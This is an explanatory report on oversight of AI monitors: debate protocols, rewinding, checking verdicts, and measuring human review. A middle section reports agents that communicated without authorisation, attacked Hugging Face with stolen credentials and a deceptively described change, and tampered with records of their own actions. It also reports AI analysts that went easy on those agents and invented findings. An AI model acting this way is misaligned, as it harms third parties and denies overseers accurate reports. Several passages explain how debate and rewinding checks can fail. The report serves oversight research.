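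*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway human judges. The 369 participants read debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon or length. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

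Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the study used only four stories and kept the same order within each. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may have been harder.

People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This difference fits the idea that judges do better when they attend to something they can check, although these people may have been more careful readers anyway. None of these experiments tested strict cross-examination, in which the judge sees only one disputed step.

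### Flaws that neither side can locate

Very long arguments are impractical to write out in full, so the 2018 proposal expands only the part in dispute. The first system splits its claim into a few subclaims, the opponent picks one, the first system splits that one, and so on until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. For example, the opponent might dispute a code change, then one function in it, then that function's call to a software library, and finally which version of the library is installed.

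Barnes reported in 2020 that cross-examination can fail because of what researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the first system falsely claims that 8,051 is a prime number. It splits the numbers from 2 to 89 into four ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent should pick the range from 68 to 89, which contains the factor 83 (8,051 = 83 × 97).

Now suppose the number is a 600-digit product of two large primes. A quick test still shows that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Both systems can establish that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither can identify which one. If the first system splits its claim into ten parts in each of 20 rounds, an opponent that guesses has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of reaching the flaw. The judge sees only that the opponent failed to find it. Barnes also came across this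 problem in practical experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the opponent (the estimator) should estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to locate the flaw. The first system (the prover) then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimate was, and it loses reward if it names the wrong direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimates.

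Suppose one of ten ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which. The estimator can reject the whole claim without locating the flaw by declaring that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever range the prover picks is probably free of factors, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another such split the error is about 1 point, so a prover that argues for a false claim this way gets very little reward.

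Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can compete with any dishonest prover by using a limited amount of extra computation. The extra amount grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each split, by a factor of at least 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so each split must contain only a few subclaims. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

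An honest prover wins only if it can answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, for some modest ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies favour a drug, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable ones to undo the majority, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

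This is a serious limit for clearances, because a single violation makes a clearance wrong. If the prover repeatedly halves a session of 4,000 actions, ρ is 2 in each round, and the product over twelve rounds is about 4,000. The proof then guarantees a useful reward signal only after thousands of debates, which is no better than if the opponent picked subclaims at random. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the judge reached the right result in a particular case. The protocol may therefore be more useful for training honest monitors than for auditing single verdicts.

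### Checking one system without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi asked whether a judge could check one AI system without an opposing one. In general the judge cannot, because a conclusion may depend on every human answer behind it, and the judge would have to check them all. Their protocols therefore cover two special cases. In the first, the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a form into which a database can be converted, and the judge needs to look up only one value. The second suits human judgement better and covers robust conclusions, which stay the same even if a small share ε of the answers changes. Such a conclusion can be false only if more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, so a random sample of a few times 1/ε answers will very probably include a wrong one.

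The sample is useful only if the system can't adjust its answers to the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this that relies on a company's control of the computer its AI runs on. Once the system has worked out all its answers, the company saves the system's state and restores it before each question. The system can't remember earlier questions, so it can't tailor its replies to them. The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the company doesn't restore.

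Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. A simple program guessed the digit from six pixels at a time, and the conclusion was the majority verdict over as many as 67 million such views. The judge checked about 76 of them, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false conclusion. The system that produced the proof took about 60 times as long as the plain calculation. The judge saved computing time only when there were more than about seven million views.

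These figures leave out the work of restoring a real model's state dozens of times. For most calculations, the judge would also have to process a full description of the calculation once, though it could reuse the result. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a plain majority vote, the judge could have sampled about as many views without any proof. The protocol becomes useful when the calculation does something more complicated with the answers.

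A clearance isn't robust, because changing one answer out of 4,000 can reverse it. The judge would again have to check thousands of actions, the work a capable opponent saves.

### What else the judge learns

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. One side can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only true evidence, selected so that it also points to neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about. Similarly, a monitor that rightly flags a deletion could choose facts that make one employee look careless.

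Holland and colleagues analysed the problem mathematically in doubly-efficient debate, where a system states a probability at each step. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so a system can shift its probabilities slightly in one direction and still win. At K = 1, it can shift each one by up to 1/2,400. Their formula guarantees a clear signal only after several million steps, so the leak may be slow in this setting. Choosing among true facts, as in the bridge example, could well leak information faster, but they haven't measured it.

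A partial remedy is to let the opponent also object to a consistent lean across many recent steps. With a window of 100 steps, the judge can detect a lean a tenth as large as the smallest it could detect in a single step, but has to check all 100 steps.

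## When checking a verdict takes as much work as reaching it

Certificates, cited evidence and cross-examination all save work by reducing a verdict to something small that a person or a simple program can check. For some verdicts nobody knows how to do this, so the only way to check them is to judge the case again. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, explains part of the difficulty, but most of it has more ordinary causes.

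### Short proofs of "yes" and of "no"

Suppose an agent has rewritten the access rules for a customer database, and the rules depend on 100 on/off settings. If some combination of settings exposes the data, a monitor can flag the change and attach that combination, and a simple program can confirm the problem. But to clear the change, the monitor has to establish that none of the roughly 10^30 combinations exposes the data.

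The question "does some combination expose the data?" belongs to a class of problems called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The reverse question, "is every combination safe?", belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates.

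Nobody knows whether NP and co-NP are the same class. If they are, every correct clearance of this kind has a short proof. Most researchers expect that they differ, in which case some correct clearances have no short proof in any format. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) gives the equivalent statement in logic, that NP = co-NP if and only if some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology (a formula that is true whatever values its variables take). The 200-terabyte proof about a² + b² = c² doesn't settle the question, because a much shorter proof of the same result might exist.

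A list of 4,000 reasons counts as a "short" proof for a log of 4,000 actions that a reviewer can judge one at a time, because the list grows only in proportion to the log. Reviewing all 98,911 clearances in the running example would take a person eight years, but it counts as an easy problem in complexity theory. The difference between NP and co-NP matters when the possible violations far outnumber the recorded actions, as they do with the 100 settings.

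Researchers have also proved little about how hard it is to find answers. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026), nobody has shown that any problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input. So researchers can't yet prove that finding a violation is harder than confirming one.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers who wanted firmer claims about hardness often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition mentions at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(εn), for some fixed ε above 0. Under a stronger version, no method does much better than trying all 2^n combinations once the conditions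 are allowed to be long enough.

Both versions are false. The complexity theorists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called OpenAI's refutation the big news of the last week of October, and Anthropic published one of its own. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which refutes the original hypothesis. The algorithms work for conditions of any fixed length, so the stronger version fails too. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extended the result beyond satisfiability. If a certificate takes t steps to check, a computer can find out whether one exists in the time given by the same formula, with t in place of n.

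None of this makes any real clearance easier to check. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is still about 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), not counting the constants hidden in the O. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, in a simplified model, that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

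Many results that relied on the hypothesis also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues rederive them from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that take time 2^(L^c) on inputs of length L, for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are not that fast, but this hypothesis is also unproved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis lasted 27 years, although Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it publicly, as he recalled in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). An overseer should probably not rest an audit on such a conjecture. Measuring how well current tools handle the cases at hand gives better evidence.

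### Ordinary reasons why a check is expensive

Most verdicts on agents are hard to check for reasons unrelated to the complexity class NP. The evidence may make sense only in its full context, the verdict may concern intent or quality, or the reviewer may lack the competence to assess the evidence.

A command that deletes a table may be routine if the user asked for it 3,000 actions earlier, but a violation if the user later withdrew the request. Quoting the command does little to help a reviewer tell which it is. Even if the monitor also quotes the request, the reviewer has to read the rest of the session to check that the user didn't withdraw it.

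A reviewer checking a verdict such as "the agent acted against the user's intent" or "this analysis is misleading" may have all the relevant text and still find no single fact that settles it. The reviewer has to weigh the whole case and form an opinion, which is the work the monitor was supposed to save. Two careful reviewers may also disagree, and then it is unclear whether either has found an error.

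The checker's competence is a separate problem, because a page of algebra is short evidence only for someone who can follow it. People used to acquire that competence by solving hard problems themselves. In an interview with The Standard, Impagliazzo said that the same researchers mostly did both the solving and the less glamorous verifying and explaining, but that AI now looks likely to do much or most of the solving. Whoever checks the result then has to learn the subject without having solved the problem.

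### Whether checking is easier than producing

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are better at checking difficult mathematics than at producing it. People labelled each step of solutions that leading models had written to recent, open-ended problems, and models then judged the same steps. The models verified steps more reliably than they produced them. This result is encouraging for a company that uses one model to monitor another of about the same ability. It is weaker evidence about human review, because the verifiers were models and the labelling alone took people more than 500 hours.

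A step in a proof is also a favourable case, since it is small and either follows or doesn't. In more open-ended work, the producer has the advantage of choosing what to make. An agent can write a program in a simple style that it knows to be safe, while a reviewer has to judge whatever program arrives. Similarly, anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes and know that the product has exactly two prime factors. As far as anyone knows, a person given only the product would have to factor it to learn this, which neither side could do in the cross-examination example.

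Checking is easy if the producer supplies the two primes. So checking open-ended work can still be easier than producing it, but the producer may have to supply something extra to make it so. For many verdicts about intent or quality, nobody knows what the producer would need to supply.

The Hacker News (2026) describes a case in which checking a result took longer than finding it. Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview look for mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms themselves. The model found the key idea of one method after about three days. Two researchers then needed nearly a month and several hundred hours to become confident that the method was correct.

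The Hacker News says the human cost was higher, but the model run cost about $100,000, and several hundred hours of a researcher's time may well cost less. The delay was probably the larger burden. The case also compares a fast model with slower people, so it doesn't show that checking the method was inherently harder than finding it. The same two researchers might have needed years to find it themselves, if they had found it at all. But an overseer mainly needs to compare what monitors can produce with what people can check.

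### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate during a test, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describe how they tried to find out what the agents had done and why.

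The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compared the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. To read them all on site, even with the work split three ways, each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 550 novels a day.

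The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed teams of subagents. In each of twelve sweeps, the model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as agents helping one another. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, examined some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, or more than 55 pages per investigator per day.

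The investigators spot-checked as much of this as they could, but had to defer to the agents for much of it. They found individual messages and pieces of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding text. For example, many of the messages used the term "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took to mean a phase of some joint project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. The analysis was also hard to follow, and often didn't highlight the most important findings.

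Reading a few whole transcripts would have solved the problem of context, but spot-checks save work when each case is small, and these transcripts were long. A transcript of only one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people who did nothing else for six ten-hour days could have read one each. Even if the AI summaries of all three had been right, the investigators could have concluded with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of all the summaries were wrong.

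Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early figure. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. An early search for deception missed that some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

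The AI analysts also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the behaviour, and it was even more lenient. It suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because "the board", meaning the other agents on the unauthorised message board, had approved the change.

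Wijk and colleagues saw no straightforward lie from either analyst, but they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere, especially since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The second opinion probably came from that model too, so it's not surprising that it failed to correct the first. A person noticed the problem only by considering what the agent had done, and the analysts were meant to replace that kind of reading.

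### Narrow questions and interpretive ones

The investigators got much firmer answers to some narrow factual questions, even though AI agents did much of that work too. One question was whether OpenAI's transcripts covered most of the agents involved. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the message board and found that 15 concerned the attack. The transcripts included the agent who wrote the message in only 3 of those 15 cases. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a much fuller set.

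On the third visit, an analysis agent searched the fuller set to find who wrote each of 100 new random messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and 6 more to a likely author, and failed on one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the message board's activity. If all 99 matches are right, one failure in 100 random draws puts the share of messages missing from the transcripts below 4.7% with 95% confidence. The sample therefore supports "over 95%", though not by much.

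A person can check this result without trusting the agent that did the tracing. Each of the 93 exact matches points to one action in one transcript, and anyone with access can check whether that action wrote the message. The messages also came from a separate record, so a missing transcript would leave messages with no author, which is how the investigators discovered that the first set of transcripts was incomplete.

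The investigators also had to work out when each action took place, because the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, though one estimate was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so this test was easier than the real task. For a further check, they asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions. The 10 times taken directly from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the 10 estimated ones were right to within a few minutes.

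Nothing comparable was available for the agents' motives. An analysis agent went through the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled their apparent reasons. It found that 97 were interested in how an automated program would score their test, and 21 in helping other agents. It also named a main motive for each agent, which was to learn about the scoring program for about 60% and to find solutions or other agents' work for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect the labels carefully and thought these two main motives were often hard to tell apart. To check a single label, a reviewer would have to read enough of a very long transcript to form an independent view of why the agent acted. Even then, the agent's stated reasons might not be its real ones.

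The finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from people had a different weakness. A reviewer can't confirm that such thoughts were rare from the examples a sweep finds, because the sweep may have missed others. Wijk and colleagues say that stronger examples may exist. The accurate timestamps don't make either finding more credible, because an analyst can locate a message correctly and still misjudge what it meant.

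### What to do when there is no cheap check

If a single verdict matters enough, a company can have it checked in full, as Anthropic did with the encryption method. It can't do that for thousands of verdicts a day, and each alternative has a drawback.

The alternative that takes the least work is often to ask a narrower question. The malicious change at Hugging Face drew two soft answers when the question was how concerning it was. A reviewer could instead have asked whether anyone had given the agent those credentials, and whether the description matched the contents. A few quoted lines might well have settled both. But narrower questions widen the statement gap, because they cover only the violations that somebody thought of, and an agent can do real harm in a session that passes every question.

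A company can also change the work so that people can check verdicts on it more easily. If OpenAI's transcripts had recorded the time of every action, the investigators would not have spent part of two visits reconstructing those times. In the database example, the company could limit the access rules to 20 on/off settings, which have about a million combinations, and a program can try them all. But this limit would also rule out harmless access rules that need more settings. People also have to design such limits before the agent starts work, and some tasks, such as writing a research plan, may not fit any useful format.

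Waiting for outcomes requires less planning. A company can keep an agent's change in a test environment for a month and see whether anything breaks. This delays good changes along with bad ones, and some violations have no visible effect. If an agent copies customer data, the database keeps working. Outcomes also reveal wrong clearances better than wrong flags, because when a flag stops an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done.

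The remaining option is to rely less on the verdict. Suppose that a missed violation costs $100,000 on average, and that a year of spot-checks has shown only that fewer than 1 clearance in 870 is wrong. The expected loss per clearance could then be as high as $115. If backups and tighter permissions reduce the damage from a miss to $1,000, the limit falls to $1.15 without any new evidence about the monitor. Those safeguards cost money and make the agent slower and less useful. They also do little about irreversible harm, such as a leak of customer data. To guard against a leak, the company has to keep the agent away from the data or pay for the full check.

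## Measuring whether human review changes anything

Most ways of auditing a monitor depend on a person who upholds or overturns its verdicts. If that person would make the same decision whether the verdict was right or wrong, the review protects nobody. A company can measure how close its review comes to this, but it needs more than the figures it usually has, which are how often reviewers overturn verdicts and how long they take.

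### The overturn gap

Review is nominal when reviewers overturn wrong verdicts no more often than right ones. This suggests a measure:

overturn gap = (share of wrong verdicts overturned) − (share of right verdicts overturned)

A perfect reviewer has a gap of 100 percentage points. A reviewer who approves everything has a gap of zero (0 − 0), and so does one who dismisses all 1,089 flags in the running example (100 − 100). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the most demanding form of effective oversight as people intervening when an output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well.

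Suppose two people each review 1,000 verdicts, 100 of which are wrong, and each overturns 100. One is good at spotting wrong verdicts, and the other picks at random.

| | Discerning reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overturned, out of 100 | 82 | 10 |
| Right verdicts overturned, out of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Overturn rate | 10% | 10% |
| Overturn gap | 80 points | 0 points |
| Wrong verdicts after the review | 36 | 180 |

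The random reviewer leaves more wrong verdicts than there were at the start, yet the overturn rates are identical.

A large gap doesn't guarantee that the review helps, because the benefit also depends on how many verdicts are wrong. If the discerning reviewer went through the 98,911 clearances in the running example, they would correct about 8 of the 10 wrong ones but also overturn about 1,980 right ones. So a company should report both rates, not just the difference.

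Time per case can mislead in the same way. Suppose both reviewers average five minutes. The discerning one spends three minutes on each of 90 routine cases and 23 minutes on each of 10 cases where something in the log looks odd. The other spends five minutes on every case reading the monitor's rationale, which is equally fluent for right and wrong verdicts. So a long time doesn't establish that real review took place, though a very short one can rule it out, since nobody can check a clearance of 4,000 actions in four seconds.

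### Planting errors in the reviewer's queue

To calculate the gap, a company has to know which verdicts are wrong. The most direct way is to plant verdicts already known to be right or wrong among the real ones.

Airports have done something similar for about two decades, in a practice called threat image projection. Their software adds prerecorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener notices each one, and immediately tells them the result. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that screeners at one European airport missed about 12% of the planted items.

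A company could adapt the method to its monitor as follows:

1. Collect violations that the monitor wrongly cleared in known-answer tests. The clearance and its rationale are then genuine, and only the case itself may be artificial.
2. Put these in the queue along with verdicts that are known to be right.
3. Tell reviewers that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones.
4. Intercept the reviewer's decision on each planted case, so that it doesn't stop a real agent or alarm another team.
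5. Tell the reviewer the right answer afterwards.

A queue of flags needs different planted cases. In the running example, 92% of flags are already wrong, so the reviewer rarely sees a flag on a real violation. The company should therefore plant known violations with correct flags and count how many the reviewer dismisses.

A few planted errors are enough to expose nominal review. Suppose a nominal reviewer overturns 5% of all verdicts, while a good one overturns 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 20 planted errors, the nominal reviewer would overturn about 1 and the good one about 12. The chance that the nominal reviewer would overturn 5 or more is only 0.3%. Ranking two good reviewers takes many more planted errors, because even with 50 the estimate of 60% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends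 pooling a screener's results to get a large enough sample, and using a large, representative library of the items screeners have to find.

Planted cases also have to look real. Some airport screeners said they had spotted planted items because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 screeners judge images from a set of 600, each with or without its planted item. In about one image in six, the item lined up oddly with the things around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without this flaw instead of 11.7%, so the flaw made the screeners look only slightly better than they were. The distortion could well be larger for monitors, since constructed transcripts can contain phrases that reveal they are artificial.

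Planting errors also changes how people work. Airport screeners are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare, and airports plant images of threats partly to counteract this. So if a company plants errors for a month to test its reviewers and then stops, they will probably catch a smaller share of errors than they did during the test.

### Judging first, and rechecking agreements

A company can also hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, then show the verdict and let the reviewer change their judgement. Suppose a reviewer at first disagrees with the monitor on 100 cases, and a third person later finds that the monitor was right on 60 and wrong on 40. If the reviewer switched to the monitor's verdict in 54 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, they switched 90% of the time whether the monitor was right or wrong, and accepted 36 errors they had initially caught.

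This takes as much work as judging every case from scratch, so a company would probably do it only for a small random share of cases. Each of these first judgements is also a spot-check of the monitor.

Another check is to have a second person rejudge a sample of the verdicts that reviewers have already upheld. Overturned verdicts tend to get a second look because somebody may object to them, but upheld verdicts rarely do. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, each reviewer upheld 900. Rejudging a random 150 of each reviewer's 900 would turn up about 3 wrong verdicts for the discerning reviewer and about 15 for the random one. Rejudging a sample of the overturned verdicts as well gives an estimate of both rates without any planted cases. When wrong verdicts are very rare, though, this method needs the same huge samples as any other random spot-check, so planting errors is more practical.

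### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem by planting errors in a coding agent's work. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning an error that still passed an automatic check. The researchers explained in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

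Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded how far each review got:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

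They fixed the other two defects without going through these stages. A company that measured activity would conclude that people had reviewed 92% of the work. But many of the checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants had such evidence in front of them but didn't see what it meant.

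Asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped much in identifying which reviews missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably distinguish the reviews that caught the defect from those that missed it. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of the difference could be because people who notice a defect also have to fix it.

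The passing check played much the same role as a monitor's clearance. One participant said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." But no group saw the same code without a passing check, so it is unclear how many of the misses came from trusting the check. The 39% is also only the first half of the overturn gap, and the other half would be how often people reject or spoil correct code.

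The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so a company that plants only easy errors could get a misleadingly high figure. Automation bias also seems to depend on the setting, since the law students who reviewed default judgments caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may also get worse the longer they work, as Anthropic suspected of the employees who reviewed its agents' commands. There is little data on fatigue among people who oversee agents, but airports have measured something similar with planted images. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which the detection rate of screeners with a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, first by 2% and then faster as the shift went on. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining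 Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

The coding experiment suggests that the effect of a reminder can also wear off quickly. Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the automatic check fail. When a silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, planting occasional errors will do little to keep reviewers attentive, though it will still measure their attention.

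Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

Some fatigue comes from asking reviewers to do too much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system graded badly.

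Faas and colleagues draw on a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control (which exhaustion can undermine) and motivation. Planted errors can show that a reviewer lacks at least one of these, but not which one. Shortening shifts in response to poor results, for example, will help little if the reviewers don't understand what they are reviewing.

### Comprehension audits

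Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to test that knowledge directly. The audits are for people at AI companies who direct and approve AI-written research, and they work as follows:

1. Independent auditors follow the company's research and select one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some contributions for their importance or for signs of weak review, and others at random.
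2. The auditors study the code, results and records before they notify the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. The meeting is an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. At least one of them has to be able to answer for each important aspect.
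4. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a model beyond what the industry generally understands.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of any system that depends on the contribution until the contributors have closed the gap. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release its work and has to withdraw affected releases. The company can appeal to a review board, and the individuals face no disciplinary action.

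Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with an invented case. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Colleagues have reviewed every change to the code. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any training run that stops early. The auditor asks to see where the code does this, but the program actually fills in a stopped run's missing scores with the median of the other runs, so a broken version could come first. Nobody on the team knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

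Seventeen random audits per quarter would almost certainly expose a 25% failure rate, but they have only a 58% chance of finding a failure if the rate is 5%. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. With the same time per audit, 17 audits would take auditors about 770 hours. No company had tried the method when Bodkin and colleagues proposed it in October 2026.

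They also present evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. They analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Where they detected no AI use, a second person reviewed about 80% of accepted changes in both periods. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell from about 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026, and to 1.4 for changes with detectable AI use. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, though the decline was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

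Over roughly the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Reviewers may therefore be spreading about as many comments as before over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line would fit a decline in attention but, as with overturn rates, could also mean that there was less to object to.

### Understanding the work and catching errors

One objection to comprehension audits is that people who understand their work may still miss a monitor's errors. A researcher could explain a training program perfectly and still approve a wrong clearance at the end of a long day. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as a complement to technical safeguards and argue that approval means little if the approver doesn't understand the system.

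In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so programming knowledge probably helps. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects, though there were only seven of them. A comprehension audit can therefore identify people who are unlikely to catch errors, but auditors need to plant errors to find out whether the others catch them.

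A company could combine the two by adapting the examination to people who review a monitor's verdicts. An auditor might pick five clearances that a reviewer upheld last week and ask the reviewer to explain, without AI help, what the agent did and what would have made each clearance wrong. A reviewer who had only read the monitor's rationale would struggle with the second question.

The auditors need expertise too, so the same problem seems to arise with them. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to be as qualified as subject experts. In the proposed trial, two auditors would spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then grade separately before comparing notes. The review board would look for signs that the auditors rely too much on AI.

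An examiner's job is also easier than it may appear because, as in cross-examination, the right question can leave little to check. The auditor in the invented case didn't have to read the whole program to find the flaw. The team leader made a specific claim, and the auditor asked to see the lines of code that would support it.

That only partly answers the objection, because asking the right question still takes expertise. Auditors may use AI to prepare, but the METR investigators who relied on AI analysts had to take much of the analysis on trust. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few independent organisations have the necessary skills, and that most of those depend on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. Two auditors who agree could also have missed the same thing.

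### What the law asks of reviewers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing.

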